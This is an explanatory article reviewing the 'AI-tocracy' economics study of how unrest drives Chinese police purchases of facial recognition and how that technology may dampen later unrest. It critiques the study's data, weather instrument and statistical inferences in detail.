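# The "AI-tocracy" study of facial recognition, unrest and innovation in China

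## What the study asked and the data it used

Facial recognition software matches a face in a photograph or video to an identity on file. Chinese police forces have bought a lot of it since the early 2010s, and Chinese firms are among its leading makers. In *AI-tocracy*, a paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether the technology helps an autocratic government keep control, and whether that government's purchases in turn advance the technology.

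The four economists answer yes, based on three findings. After unrest in an area, the local police buy more facial recognition. Areas that already own more of it have less unrest in conditions that would normally lead people to protest. Firms that win police contracts after unrest later register more software, including software for private businesses. The economists use "AI-tocracy" for the stable state that could result, in which AI entrenches the regime and the regime's purchases sustain AI innovation.

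### The argument

Economists have mostly expected autocracy to hinder innovation. Inventors in an autocracy have little protection if the ruler decides to seize their firms, so they have less reason to build them. The ruler also has reason to fear invention, because new industries and new wealth erode the income and power that come from controlling the old ones. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, add that censorship restricts the information scientists work with. They concluded that authoritarian institutions still hurt innovation, other things equal, but that AI might be a partial exception because state surveillance produces the large datasets on which AI systems train. They left open which effect is stronger.

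Beraja and colleagues argue that the usual expectation can fail when a technology helps a ruler stay in power and the ruler's spending on it produces innovation for other uses. A better water cannon might meet the first condition without improving anyone else's products. AI could plausibly meet both. Autocrats can use its predictions to identify people and judge who is likely to protest. AI also depends on data, and a firm that handles police video may get more faces to train on than most private customers could supply. If the firm can reuse the data or the trained algorithm, it can build products for shops and offices too. Contract money also helps by covering the fixed costs of development.

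These effects would still have to outweigh the ways autocracy usually holds back innovation, and "AI-tocracy" says they will not necessarily do so. But it does suggest that a regime with a lasting need for AI has a reason not to seize AI firms' property, which would weaken the old objection that the threat of seizure discourages innovation.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues made their claim more cautious as they revised *AI-tocracy*. In the August 2021 draft, they called the relationship a "symbiosis" and wrote that their results "establish the conditions" for sustained AI innovation under the Chinese regime. In the March 2022 draft, they called it "mutually reinforcing" and wrote that the results "suggest the possibility" of such innovation. They kept both changes in the published paper.

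The drafts also gave several pages to historical parallels, which the authors later moved to an online appendix. The Soviet state funded what became the world's largest community of scientists and engineers, and gained missiles and the prestige of Sputnik, the first satellite. Imperial Germany funded research institutes partly to serve its army and navy, and those institutes also produced industrial advances and Nobel Prize-winning science. The authors' democratic example is DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose projects led to the internet. These cases are weak evidence because the authors picked places where state money and strong science went together, and would have left out an autocracy that paid for science and got little.

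*AI-tocracy* explicitly does not claim that AI is "yet" the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of the country's AI. It claims that AI supplies one component of the state's coercive power, and that repression contributes to AI innovation. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja added that the study does not contradict the research linking democratic institutions to faster growth.

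### Unrest, contracts and software

Testing the argument requires records of unrest, police purchases and what the firms made. The authors matched the first two by quarter and by prefecture, the level of Chinese local government below the province.

The unrest data come from GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, which uses software to extract what happened, where and when from news reports around the world. The authors kept three of its twenty top-level event types and found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. "Protests" include demonstrations and hunger strikes. "Demands" are calls for things such as material aid or a change of leader. "Threats" cover threatened boycotts and expressions of political dissent. The authors don't calculate the share of each type, but the averages in the paper's summary table imply that only about a quarter of the events are protests,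 so "unrest" in this study mostly means reported demands and threats.

"AI-tocracy" takes its purchase data from 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019, recorded in a database that the Ministry of Finance maintains. The researchers identified facial-recognition contracts by their seller. They used Tianyancha, a commercial database of Chinese companies, to list 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI, checked the list by hand against the firms' descriptions and products, and matched it to the contracts. They then classified the matched contracts by buyer. Public security buyers include police departments, border and national-security units, domestic-security offices and various "smart city" departments, but not public banks, hospitals or schools. Any purchase for a national surveillance programme such as Skynet also counts as public security.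 This produced 28,023 public security contracts, which went to 1,095 of the firms, and 6,557 contracts with other public bodies.

In one of these contracts, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, a province in the far northeast, hired an AI firm on August 29, 2018 to expand its system for collecting identity information. The contract called for facial recognition covering at least 30 million people, close to the population of the province.

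"AI-tocracy" measures firms' output by counting software registrations, which Chinese firms must file with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for new releases and major upgrades. To identify whom each product was for, the researchers labelled 13,000 products by hand, then trained a neural network on the descriptions to sort the rest into government, commercial and general software. For instance, a "visual recognition system for smart retail" is commercial, while a method for synchronising cameras, with no stated user, is general.

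"AI-tocracy" also uses several smaller datasets. It counts surveillance cameras from 17,306 police contracts, estimating the number from the contract's price where the notice did not give one. Its police hiring data come from a recruitment company's website, with desk jobs separated from street jobs partly by hand and partly by keyword. The study uses daily readings from 260 weather stations to isolate the part of unrest that varies with the weather, and a list of 176 export deals to identify which firms sold abroad.

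### What the news misses

GDELT includes only events that journalists report, and they report very few of the protests in China. Zhang and Pan (2019) built another dataset, CASM-China, by training image and text classifiers to find posts about protests on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. They then compared CASM-China with other datasets for the first half of 2016.

| Collection | What it draws on | Events, January–June 2016 |
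|---|---|---|
| Wickedonna | Hand-collected protest archive | 11,085 |
| CASM-China | Weibo posts | 10,499 |
| China Labour Bulletin | Hand-collected, labour protests only | 1,455 |
| GDELT | World news | 299 |
| WiseNews | Over 1,500 Chinese, Hong Kong and Taiwanese newspapers | 276 |
| ICEWS | World news, stricter filter | 25 |

CASM-China has roughly 35 times as many events as GDELT. However, it has no events in parts of Tibet and Xinjiang, and Zhang and Pan trained it partly on the Wickedonna archive, so the near-agreement between those two is weaker evidence than it looks. But even the labour protests alone outnumber all of GDELT's events by almost five to one. Zhang and Pan also ran their own method on newspapers (the WiseNews row) and got about as few events as GDELT did. This suggests that GDELT's low count is due more to news coverage than to its software.

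Göbel and Steinhardt (2022) reached a similar result in *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* by hand-coding 3,107 protests in three Chinese megacities from 2014 to 2016. They found 115 times as many protests on social media as in English-language international news. Social media included the small and peaceful protests that other sources often left out. They advise scholars to be cautious with news-based event data from regimes that censor heavily.

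Beraja and colleagues give several responses to the worry about censorship. They write that Chinese authorities have generally not targeted local unrest for censorship, and that some scholars think the central government benefits from such reporting because it reveals what local officials would rather hide. GDELT's event types also differ in political sensitivity, so the researchers can check whether their results vary by type. Their counts are also very similar to those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster.

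These replies are only partial answers. The authors support their claim about light censorship with research on social media, but GDELT draws on news reports, and Göbel and Steinhardt say China's domestic press covers protest sporadically at best. Radio Free Asia is also a news organisation, so its count could agree with GDELT's while both miss the same thousands of wage disputes.

If reporters missed the same share of unrest everywhere and in every quarter, the shortfall would change little besides the scale of the numbers. Random gaps would tend to hide a real relationship rather than create a false one. Gaps that depend on the police are a bigger problem. Göbel and Steinhardt expect a protest to reach the international news more easily when it is large or violent, or when the authorities respond with force. GDELT may therefore over-represent the events that alarmed the local police, and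 a finding about how police respond to those events may not hold for ordinary, unreported ones. Reporting may also decline where control tightens, which would look like calm in the data.

### What the contract and software records miss

A procurement notice records a purchase but does not show whether anyone installed or used the system, and purchases made without a public notice are missing from the data. The study's main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by central and provincial governments, because it requires a buyer in a particular prefecture. This omission may matter little in most of the country, but in Xinjiang, the region best known for mass surveillance, the provincial government issued almost 40 percent of the public security AI contracts.

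Identifying the technology by its seller adds a different kind of noise. The list of firms includes Hikvision, which makes surveillance hardware, and some AI units of large technology groups, so a contract can enter the data even if facial recognition was a small part of the order. The "smart city" departments are also an imprecise match for public security, since many of them manage traffic. In the 2021 draft, Beraja and colleagues dropped buyers with an unclear link to public security and found that their software results still held.

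The software records appear complete for the one firm the authors could check. Megvii, a large facial-recognition firm, listed 103 software releases when it filed to sell shares in Hong Kong, and all 103 appear in the data. Records for less prominent firms may be less complete.

The neural network that sorted the software reached a median accuracy of 98 percent on what a product does, but only 72 percent on whom it is for. The later claim about spillovers into private markets depends on this second classification. The authors report that when the network errs, it tends to label products general rather than commercial. If so, the commercial count is probably too low. But in a word list in the online appendix by Beraja and colleagues, the most common words in the government category include company names such as Hisense, which suggests that the network may be classifying products partly by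 who made them instead of who would buy them.

The authors acknowledge that software registrations mostly capture "micro-inventions", new products that use a frontier technology without necessarily advancing it. But they find that firms with more registered software have a higher market value, so the count tracks something investors pay for.

### Reading the numbers

The main dataset has 8,167 rows, each covering one prefecture in one quarter. The rows average 2.4 unrest events, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) of 18.5. Because a count cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation this much larger than the average means that most rows must have few or no events while a small number have a great many. The study reports most of its results in standard deviations, so a "one standard deviation increase in unrest" means 18 or 19 additional events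 in a single quarter, which would be extraordinary for most prefectures.

The summary table does not match the text. Multiplying its averages by its 8,167 rows, a calculation not in the paper, gives about 19,800 unrest events, more than twice the 9,267 that the authors say they found. The same calculation gives about 18,700 contracts with non-police bodies, against 6,557 in the text, and about 13,800 public security contracts, against 28,023. The exclusion of provincial and central buyers might explain the lower public security figure, but it cannot explain the two higher figures. A different table in the 2021 draft shows 12.9 police contracts and 3.0 non-police contracts per million residents, which matches the ratio in the text, so the error is more likely to be in the summary table. The authors do not reconcile the figures in their data section or in the notes to the table.

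An error in these data may be harmless. If every unrest count were doubled, for example, results expressed in standard deviations would stay the same. An error that affected some prefectures more than others would be a problem. Mixing up police and non-police contracts would also be a problem, because "AI-tocracy" later uses the non-police contracts as a comparison group.

A standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate, roughly how far it would typically move if researchers could draw the sample again. By convention, an estimate is called statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. Fixed effects make comparisons fairer. "AI-tocracy" gives every prefecture its own baseline, which removes permanent differences between prefectures, such as Beijing having more police and foreign correspondents than a rural prefecture in Gansu. It also gives every quarter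 its own baseline, which removes changes that affected the whole country at once, such as a national surveillance campaign. It then tests whether a prefecture buys more than usual, for itself and for that quarter, after more unrest than usual. Fixed effects cannot remove local changes that raise unrest and purchases at the same time, such as when a factory closure brings workers onto the streets in the same months that a new police chief arrives with a bigger budget.

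## Whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition

Beraja and colleagues use one equation to test whether police buy more facial recognition after unrest:

$$AI_{i,t+1} = \beta\,Unrest_{i,t} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $Unrest_{i,t}$ is the unrest in prefecture $i$ during quarter $t$, and $AI_{i,t+1}$ is the facial recognition that its public security agencies buy in the following quarter, since a contract takes time to arrange. The terms $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_i$ are quarter and prefecture fixed effects. $X_i$ stands for local characteristics such as GDP, population and government revenue. Its coefficient $\delta_t$ lets their influence change over time, so that a good year for rich prefectures isn't mistaken for an effect of unrest. The error term $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ covers everything the equation leaves out. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how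 much more a prefecture buys after a quarter with more unrest than usual.

The estimate of $\beta$ is about 0.20, more than four times its standard error of about 0.04, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation is associated with an increase in procurement of about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate ranges only from 0.196 to 0.205 with different sets of controls, including one for the AI stock, the contracts a prefecture has already accumulated.

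The link between unrest and police purchases of facial recognition also holds for each type of unrest. In their September 2022 draft, Beraja and colleagues reported estimates of 0.15 for protests, 0.12 for demands and 0.20 for threats. They take this as a sign that uneven censorship isn't producing the result.

They then estimate how purchases change from two quarters before the unrest to three quarters after it. Purchases are only slightly higher before the unrest, jump in the quarter after it, and then fade. This is good evidence against explanations based on gradual change, such as a growing city getting both more protests and more police equipment. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on sudden change. For example, if a city starts demolishing a neighbourhood, residents may protest in one quarter and the city may order cameras for the new district in the next, even though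 the protest didn't cause the purchase.

### What the estimate means in contracts

The result can be converted into contracts using the paper's summary table, though the authors don't do this. One standard deviation of unrest is about 18.5 events, and one standard deviation of public security procurement is about 3.5 contracts. So 18.5 more events go with about 0.7 more contracts, or roughly one additional contract for every 27 additional events.

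The average prefecture has 2.4 unrest events and 1.7 contracts per quarter. At one extra contract for every 27 events, unrest would account for less than a tenth of a contract per quarter, or about 5 percent of what the average prefecture buys. So even if the estimate is entirely causal, police make most of these purchases for other reasons. This calculation is rough because the averages in that table don't match the totals in the text.

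The regression also assumes that every additional event has the same effect, which is doubtful when unrest is so unevenly spread. A straight line fitted to such data depends heavily on the few prefectures and quarters with very high counts. The estimate of 0.20 could mostly reflect a handful of large cities, while police in a prefecture that goes from no events to two buy nothing. Taking the logarithm of the counts or dropping the largest cities would help settle this, but "AI-tocracy" mentions neither check when presenting the result.

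"AI-tocracy" describes the outcome as procurement "per capita" in its text but as the number of contracts in the note under its results table. The conversion above uses the note's definition. If the definition in the text is right, the conversion is wrong, but the 0.20 is unaffected.

### How the weather instrument works

To deal with sudden local causes, "AI-tocracy" uses the weather to find unrest that arises for reasons unrelated to police purchasing. If a storm affects whether people protest but has no other connection to police contracts, then a demolition or a new budget can't explain the purchases that follow storm-related unrest. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument.

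The method has four steps:

1. Take 18 daily weather readings for each prefecture from the nearest station, including temperature, rain, thunder, wind and visibility.
2. Combine the readings with one another, and with a flag for whether unrest occurred in at least one other prefecture that day. The flag is there because weather can only tip people into protesting if they already have something to protest about.
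3. Let LASSO, a regression method that discards weak predictors, choose the combinations that best predict local unrest. This stops the researchers from picking whichever ones suit them.
4. Add up the daily predictions for each quarter, and estimate how procurement responds to the predicted unrest.

This gives estimates between 0.35 and 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.08. Beraja and colleagues argue that officials would respond even to unrest triggered by the weather, because they may not know the cause and because any protest can make another more likely.

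The estimates that use weather as an instrument are nearly double the original 0.20, and the authors offer two possible reasons. Errors in the unrest counts would pull the original estimate towards zero, and the instrument could correct for that. Alternatively, the places where weather affects unrest most may own little facial recognition so far, and may therefore have the most reason to buy it. The new estimates could also be too high because weather affects purchases in some way other than through unrest.

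### Problems with the weather instrument

An instrument only works if it affects the outcome through the one route under study. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, rain, go away*, reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 ways weather might break this rule. He argues that researchers have used weather to isolate the effects of many different things, and each of those things is another route by which weather could affect the outcome. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science website, plausible side effects of weather are often large enough to overturn published results.

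Thunder, which matters most in this case, has the same problem. A World Bank blog post on lightning as an instrument describes a 2023 study that used lightning strikes to predict landline coverage in China, which could affect how people organise protests and how journalists hear of them. Lightning also damages outdoor electronics, so police might order new cameras after a stormy quarter even if nobody had protested.

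"AI-tocracy" partly addresses the concern that weather affects procurement in ways other than through unrest. Local income and government revenue both respond to weather, but controlling for them doesn't change the result. The paper also reports running LASSO on the weather readings without the indicator for unrest elsewhere. LASSO found nothing that predicted procurement, though it might have if police were simply replacing storm-damaged cameras.

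But they also report that weather alone does not strongly predict unrest. The instrument therefore gets its power from combining local weather with unrest elsewhere, so it does not rely on weather alone. In effect, the method compares thundery places with other places when unrest is high across the country. Those places could differ for reasons unrelated to thunder. For example, thunder is most common in southern China, which also has much of the country's export industry, so a fall in exports could affect both unrest and police budgets there. The controls for GDP and revenue should account for some of this.

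The flag is also puzzling. The study's 9,267 events average more than three a day over seven years (a calculation not in the paper). Unless they were concentrated on relatively few days, there was unrest somewhere on most days, so thunder combined with the flag should be nearly the same as thunder alone. Yet only one of the two predicts unrest well.

Neighbouring prefectures also have similar weather. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows that when nearby places have similar rainfall and similar trends in the outcome, standard tests can find effects that don't exist, in up to 99 percent of simulated cases. *AI-tocracy* covers 344 prefectures but uses only 260 weather stations, so some neighbours have identical readings. It calculates standard errors as if each prefecture were independent of the others, which could make the instrumented estimates look more precise than they are. A useful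 check would be to re-run the analysis with weather from the wrong year, which should show no effect.

The explanation of why weather matters changed as well. In CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* (2022), a panel discussion at a Washington think tank, Yang said that good weather encourages large public gatherings. The draft from that September calls the variable "fine weather". But in the same draft, LASSO selected thunder combined with unrest elsewhere in eight of ten random splits of the data, always with a positive weight, and selected no other predictor in more than four. More thunder went with more unrest, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that good weather draws crowds.

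In the published version, the authors call the variable "conducive weather" and add that extreme weather can provoke unrest by causing hardship that the government may handle badly. This explanation fits the use of thunder better, but it also makes the instrument less convincing, because a storm severe enough to cause hardship could also bring emergency funds and repair contracts.

Finally, the size of the estimate depends on chance, because the procedure splits the data at random, using a number called the seed. The authors used a seed of one throughout, which gave 0.377 in their baseline version. They report in a footnote that the median estimate across the first 100 seeds was 0.241. That is still positive, and still statistically significant if its standard error is also about 0.08. It would imply about 22 events per contract, compared with 14 for 0.377 (neither conversion is in the paper).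 The median would have been a better headline figure, and using it removes most of the gap between the two methods.

"AI-tocracy" also reports several other versions of this estimate. One uses only rain, thunder and wind instead of the long list of weather readings. Another counts unrest elsewhere over a week instead of a day. Others use LIML and JIVE, two estimators that are less prone to bias when instruments are weak. Every version gave a statistically significant estimate between about 0.20 and 0.40, so the result is unlikely to come from one quirk of the LASSO procedure. But all of these versions still combine local weather with unrest elsewhere, so they share the original instrument's main weakness. The timing of purchases is better evidence than the weather instrument that unrest has an effect.

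### Cameras and police staff

Beraja and colleagues find that police also buy high-resolution cameras, which supply the images for facial recognition, and that the timing is similar. Police would have little reason to buy the cameras if they were buying facial recognition only to appear to be responding to a protest.

| Police purchases in the next quarter | Ordinary estimate | With weather instrument |
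|---|---|---|
| Facial-recognition contracts | 0.20–0.21 | 0.35–0.38 |
| Surveillance cameras | 0.42–0.44 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Contracts multiplied by cameras | 0.67–0.68 | 0.97–1.07 |

*Standard deviations of purchases for one standard deviation more unrest.*

The camera result is not fully independent of the facial-recognition result. The authors identify facial-recognition contracts by their seller, so a single order from Hikvision could count as both a facial-recognition contract and a camera purchase.

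The camera figures are also implausibly large for a typical prefecture. They imply nearly 300 additional cameras per unrest event when converted in the same way as the contracts, and an event can be as minor as a reported demand. A few very large orders in big cities more likely explain the figures. The last row multiplies contracts by cameras, which exaggerates such extremes further.

The evidence on staffing shows how hiring changes after police buy facial recognition, not after unrest. One year after a police department buys more of the technology, it hires fewer officers, and a larger share of those it hires work at desks. "AI-tocracy" interprets this as software replacing patrols and creating work for people who analyse its output.

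The evidence that hiring fell is weak, though. In the September 2022 draft, the fall is 0.072 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.039, which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the paper describes hiring as "significantly lower". That is about six fewer hires in a prefecture that averages 59 a year (a conversion not in the paper). The rise of four to five percentage points in the share of desk jobs is statistically significant. Neither result rules out the simpler explanation that departments hired less because buying software left less money for salaries.

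### What police say they are buying

Procurement notices can give some idea of the motive for a purchase, which the regressions can't measure. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 notices for surveillance technology from 2004 to May 2020. Some include long supplements that explain why officials want the equipment, while others leave the reason implicit.

Some procurement notices clearly involve political control. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes a system for monitoring crowd density that a township office in Guangdong province sought in 2019. The office handled petitions and "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest. Other notices are for cameras that can follow people through large, disorderly crowds, or for software that can reconstruct a person's route from images of their face.

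But police use the same systems against ordinary crime. At the CSIS event, Paul Mozur, a *New York Times* reporter who has studied these purchases, said that local police load the software with watchlists that include thieves and people with mental illness as well as dissidents and petitioners, who take complaints to higher authorities. According to Mozur, police strongly believe the systems have reduced theft. So a contract signed after a protest may have more than one purpose, and the paper's label "politically motivated" is an inference from the contract's timing.

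Mozur also said that police in Shanghai and Hangzhou already use the technology well, but that elsewhere it may take a big protest to push them into using it. This supports the paper's interpretation, although he was commenting on its results and not offering separate evidence for them.

Local governments also often buy equipment as they carry out surveillance campaigns ordered by the central government, according to ChinaFile. Its *Budgeting for Surveillance* found more than 14.3 billion renminbi of purchases that referred to one of these campaigns, Project Sharp Eyes. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that surveillance notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019. Fortune (2020) reported from the same research that almost a third of Chinese counties bought surveillance equipment in 2019.

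The quarter fixed effects don't control for differences in when each prefecture joined such a campaign. If Beijing sent money sooner to places that had just had unrest, the finding that unrest led to purchases would still be correct, but Beijing would have made the decision rather than the local police.

It is also unclear whether police can respond within a quarter. The gap between an event in one quarter and a contract in the next can range from a day to almost six months. That seems long enough to expand an existing system or approve a project that was already waiting for money, but short for planning a citywide network from nothing and putting it out to tender. "AI-tocracy" gives no evidence on how long these purchases usually take. If the time varied a lot, the increase should be spread over several quarters, but the study finds that it fades after one. The pattern fits best with unrest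 speeding up purchases that police had already considered.

### Independent checks

No independent reanalysis of *AI-tocracy* has turned up. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, a large project, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) re-examined 110 papers that leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. *AI-tocracy* may be among them, but this is unconfirmed. In another large project, *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used AI to re-run studies from three political science journals, so they would not have included *AI-tocracy*, which appeared in an economics journal.

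The results for those 110 papers give a rough idea of what a reanalysis of *AI-tocracy* might find. When Brodeur and colleagues made different but reasonable choices with the same data, 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. Only 45 percent did when they changed how the outcome was measured. The confusion between contracts and contracts per person is therefore an obvious place to start.

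## Whether facial recognition reduces later unrest

Comparing unrest in prefectures that own a lot of facial recognition with unrest in those that own little would be misleading, because police buy more of the technology after unrest, and unrest tends to persist. Beraja and colleagues report a correlation of 0.30 between a prefecture's unrest in one quarter and the next. A city with a long-running land dispute could therefore own a lot of facial recognition and have more unrest than its neighbours, even if the technology reduced unrest.

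The authors look instead at periods when conditions the police can't control, such as the weather, make unrest more likely. Suppose two prefectures have equally stormy quarters during a period of widespread unrest, but one has bought more facial recognition technology. If the technology helps police keep control, unrest should rise less in that prefecture.

### The main estimate

The test uses this equation:

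$$Unrest_{i,t} = \beta_1 Stock_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 Weather_{i,t} + \beta_3\,(Weather_{i,t} \times Stock_{i,t-1}) + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

$Weather_{i,t}$ is conducive weather, the amount of unrest the weather model predicts for prefecture $i$ in quarter $t$. $Stock_{i,t-1}$ is the prefecture's AI stock up to the previous quarter. The remaining terms are the same fixed effects and local characteristics as in the procurement equation. Unrest, weather and stock are measured in standard deviations from their averages, so zero means an average amount.

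The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the effect of weather conducive to unrest in a prefecture with an average AI stock, and $\beta_1$ is the effect of a larger stock in a quarter with average weather. The coefficient of interest, $\beta_3$, measures how much a larger stock changes the effect of the weather, and it should be negative if facial recognition reduces unrest.

Beraja and colleagues estimate $\beta_2$ at 0.918 and $\beta_3$ at −0.227. In a prefecture with an average stock, one standard deviation more conducive weather therefore goes with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. If the stock is one standard deviation above average, the increase is 0.918 − 0.227, or about 0.69, which is one quarter smaller. That is about 13 extra events instead of 17 (a conversion not in the paper). In their September 2022 draft, they wrote that the larger stock "halves" the weather effect, but the coefficients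 were the same, and "one-quarter" in the published version is correct.

The estimate of $\beta_3$ is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.115, so it is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but narrowly misses the usual 5 percent level. A 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the estimate and its standard error, runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The estimate is −0.273 with a control for population and −0.266 with all the controls, and both are significant at the 5 percent level.

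These standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because conducive weather is itself estimated and the notes to the results table mention no adjustment for that. "AI-tocracy" also describes no check with different random seeds for this result, although it describes one for the procurement result.

### The effect on total unrest

Unrest could respond less to the weather without falling overall. In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more AI stock is associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. That is about 0.15 events per quarter, or 6 percent of the average prefecture's 2.4 (neither the 0.15 nor the 6 percent is in the paper). With all the controls, the coefficient shrinks to −0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

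The coefficient for average weather also gives the equation's prediction for unrest across the whole sample. Because the equation is linear, any predicted reduction in unrest when weather is more conducive to unrest than average comes with a matching increase when it is less conducive. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the predicted increase is not statistically significant.

The evidence supports a claim about surges in unrest, and "cuts by one-quarter" does not mean a quarter less unrest. The result still has a reasonable defence. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, which would push the coefficient on the stock upwards and could hide a real fall in average unrest. A government may also care more about preventing occasional surges than about a low, steady level of complaints.

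The paper's graph of the result may also exaggerate the contrast, because it compares prefectures whose stocks of contracts are two standard deviations above and below the average. A prefecture cannot have fewer than zero contracts, and for quarterly purchases zero is only about half a standard deviation below the average. If the accumulated stock is similarly uneven, no real prefecture has a stock close to the lower of the two values.

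### Facial recognition combined with cameras

Beraja and colleagues then replace the AI stock with the stock of facial recognition multiplied by the stock of surveillance cameras. The interaction with weather is now −0.569. They describe this as cutting the weather effect in half, but relative to the weather effect of 0.911, the cut is about 62 percent.

However, the combined stock's own coefficient is +0.246. This converts to about 4.6 more events per quarter, nearly twice the overall average, in prefectures with one standard deviation more of the stock and average weather. The equation predicts that a larger stock goes with less unrest only when conducive weather is more than about 0.43 standard deviations above its mean, the point where the two coefficients cancel out (0.246 ÷ 0.569).

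Cameras and facial recognition are unlikely to cause all this extra unrest. Cities with a lot of unrest probably buy both. If so, the purchases reflect local conditions that the fixed effects have not removed, and those conditions could also affect how a city responds to the weather.

Cameras alone had no detectable effect in the September 2022 draft, where their interaction with weather was +0.057, with a standard error of 0.079. This fits the authors' view that police need software to make use of the footage. It doesn't establish that cameras and facial recognition work better together, because the authors put only the product of the two in the equation. A proper test would include facial recognition, cameras and their product together, each interacted with weather.

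### Rival explanations

Prefectures that buy a lot of facial recognition differ from others in many ways, any of which could make them less sensitive to the weather. "AI-tocracy" checks several of these differences by replacing the AI stock with another variable.

| Variable interacted with conducive weather | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition (main result) | −0.227 | 0.115 |
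| Non-police facial recognition | −0.044 | 0.030 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.011 | 0.019 |
| Local leader's career incentives | 0.000 | 0.007 |

*Estimates with controls for local GDP. A negative number means that weather has less effect where the variable is larger.*

Lower unrest might instead reflect better local government, since a local government that adopts new technology may also be well run and so give people less reason to protest. If so, facial recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks should appear to reduce unrest as much as facial recognition bought by police. Beraja and colleagues find that it doesn't. The coefficient for non-police purchases is small and not statistically significant.

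But a significant estimate and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. The authors report no test of the difference between −0.227 and −0.044. If the two estimates were independent, their difference of 0.18 would have a standard error of about 0.12 and would not be statistically significant. They aren't independent, because they come from the same prefectures, so a proper test might or might not find a significant difference. The paper's conflicting counts of police and non-police contracts add to the uncertainty.

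Prefectures with larger AI stocks have often had more unrest, which might have changed how they respond to the next shock. The authors find no sign of this, but they look only at unrest in the previous quarter, whereas the AI stock builds up over years. They also note that past unrest could make people readier to protest or make the authorities more repressive. An estimate near zero could mean that these two effects cancel out.

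Leaders hoping for promotion might buy facial recognition and also suppress unrest in other ways. The authors estimate each city leader's chance of promotion from age, time in office and rank, and find that it makes no difference. This finding is precisely estimated, but the test may not be comparable with the main result. In the September 2022 draft, the weather effect is 0.45 in this test and 0.92 in the main result, and the notes to the table don't explain the difference.

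Hiring more police after unrest could also reduce later unrest. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues keep the AI stock in the equation and add past police hiring and its interaction with the weather. The coefficient for facial recognition barely changes, from −0.266 to −0.272. This is the most convincing of the checks because it estimates both effects together. The check covers only hiring, though. Police could also detain organisers or bring in officers from elsewhere, and local officials could settle the dispute that caused the protest.

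### Less unrest or less news

Police who buy facial recognition might also get better at keeping unrest out of the news. The GDELT count would then fall even if people protested as much as before.

Beraja and colleagues reply that they find similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. The estimates in the September 2022 draft vary more than this suggests. The interaction is −0.176 for protests, −0.055 for demands and −0.327 for threats. This reduces the weather effect by about a third for protests and threats, but by only 5 percent for demands. With the GDP control, only the estimate for protests is statistically significant, and only at the 10 percent level.

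The results are some evidence against censorship as the explanation. The authors consider threats less politically sensitive than the other types of unrest, so censorship should have reduced them less than protests, but threats apparently fell at least as much. Facial recognition doesn't fit this pattern well either, because cameras should deter public gatherings more than threatened boycotts or statements of dissent. The estimates are too imprecise to support either explanation with much confidence.

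Comparing types of unrest also can't detect censorship that affects all of them. If local police kept reporters away or pressed editors to drop stories, all three counts would fall. A better check would use a source that depends less on journalists, such as the social media posts that Zhang and Pan collected. If unrest recorded in these posts also responded less to the weather in prefectures with more facial recognition, censorship of the news could not be the whole explanation.

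### Changes over time and differences in size

The equation has a single weather coefficient for the whole period. The AI stock is a running total of contracts, so it can only grow. If weather had less effect on recorded unrest in later years for any reason, the change could appear in the results as an effect of facial recognition. For example, more grievances might have moved online, or international news coverage of local disputes might have declined.

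The quarter fixed effects don't solve this, because they don't remove changes in how strongly unrest responds to the weather. Giving conducive weather a separate coefficient for each quarter would address the problem, since the test would then compare prefectures with larger and smaller stocks in the same quarter. Neither the main tables in *AI-tocracy* nor the appendix to the 2022 draft includes this version.

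The comparison with non-police contracts suggests that a nationwide change over time is unlikely to explain the whole result, although it could explain some of it. Non-police contracts also grew steadily, so a purely nationwide change should have made them look effective too. Their coefficient is negative but much smaller than the one for police contracts.

Population raises a similar problem. A storm that increases unrest by a tenth adds many events in a huge city and almost none in a small prefecture. If the AI stock is a count of contracts, large cities will tend to have the largest stocks, which would make it harder to find that facial recognition reduces the weather effect. The evidence for a reduction would then be stronger than it looks. But if the stock is contracts per resident, as a note in the 2022 draft's appendix says, some small prefectures could have large stocks and little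 unrest for the weather to increase. That could produce a negative coefficient even if the technology did nothing. The population control doesn't solve this problem, because it adjusts for the level of unrest and not for how unrest responds to weather.

### How surveillance might prevent a protest

Beraja and colleagues suggest that facial recognition would reduce unrest by helping police identify new faces at protests, track people they consider suspicious, and deter others from joining. But the researchers have no data on how officers used the systems or whom they arrested, so the study doesn't show whether it works this way.

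At the 2022 CSIS event, the reporter Paul Mozur described one way facial recognition can work. With a watchlist, police can follow perhaps 300 people instead of 10,000. The software records each apparent sighting, so officers can trace a person's movements after a protest. It can also alert police in advance. If a known petitioner appears near a train station, for instance, police may try to stop them from travelling to Beijing.

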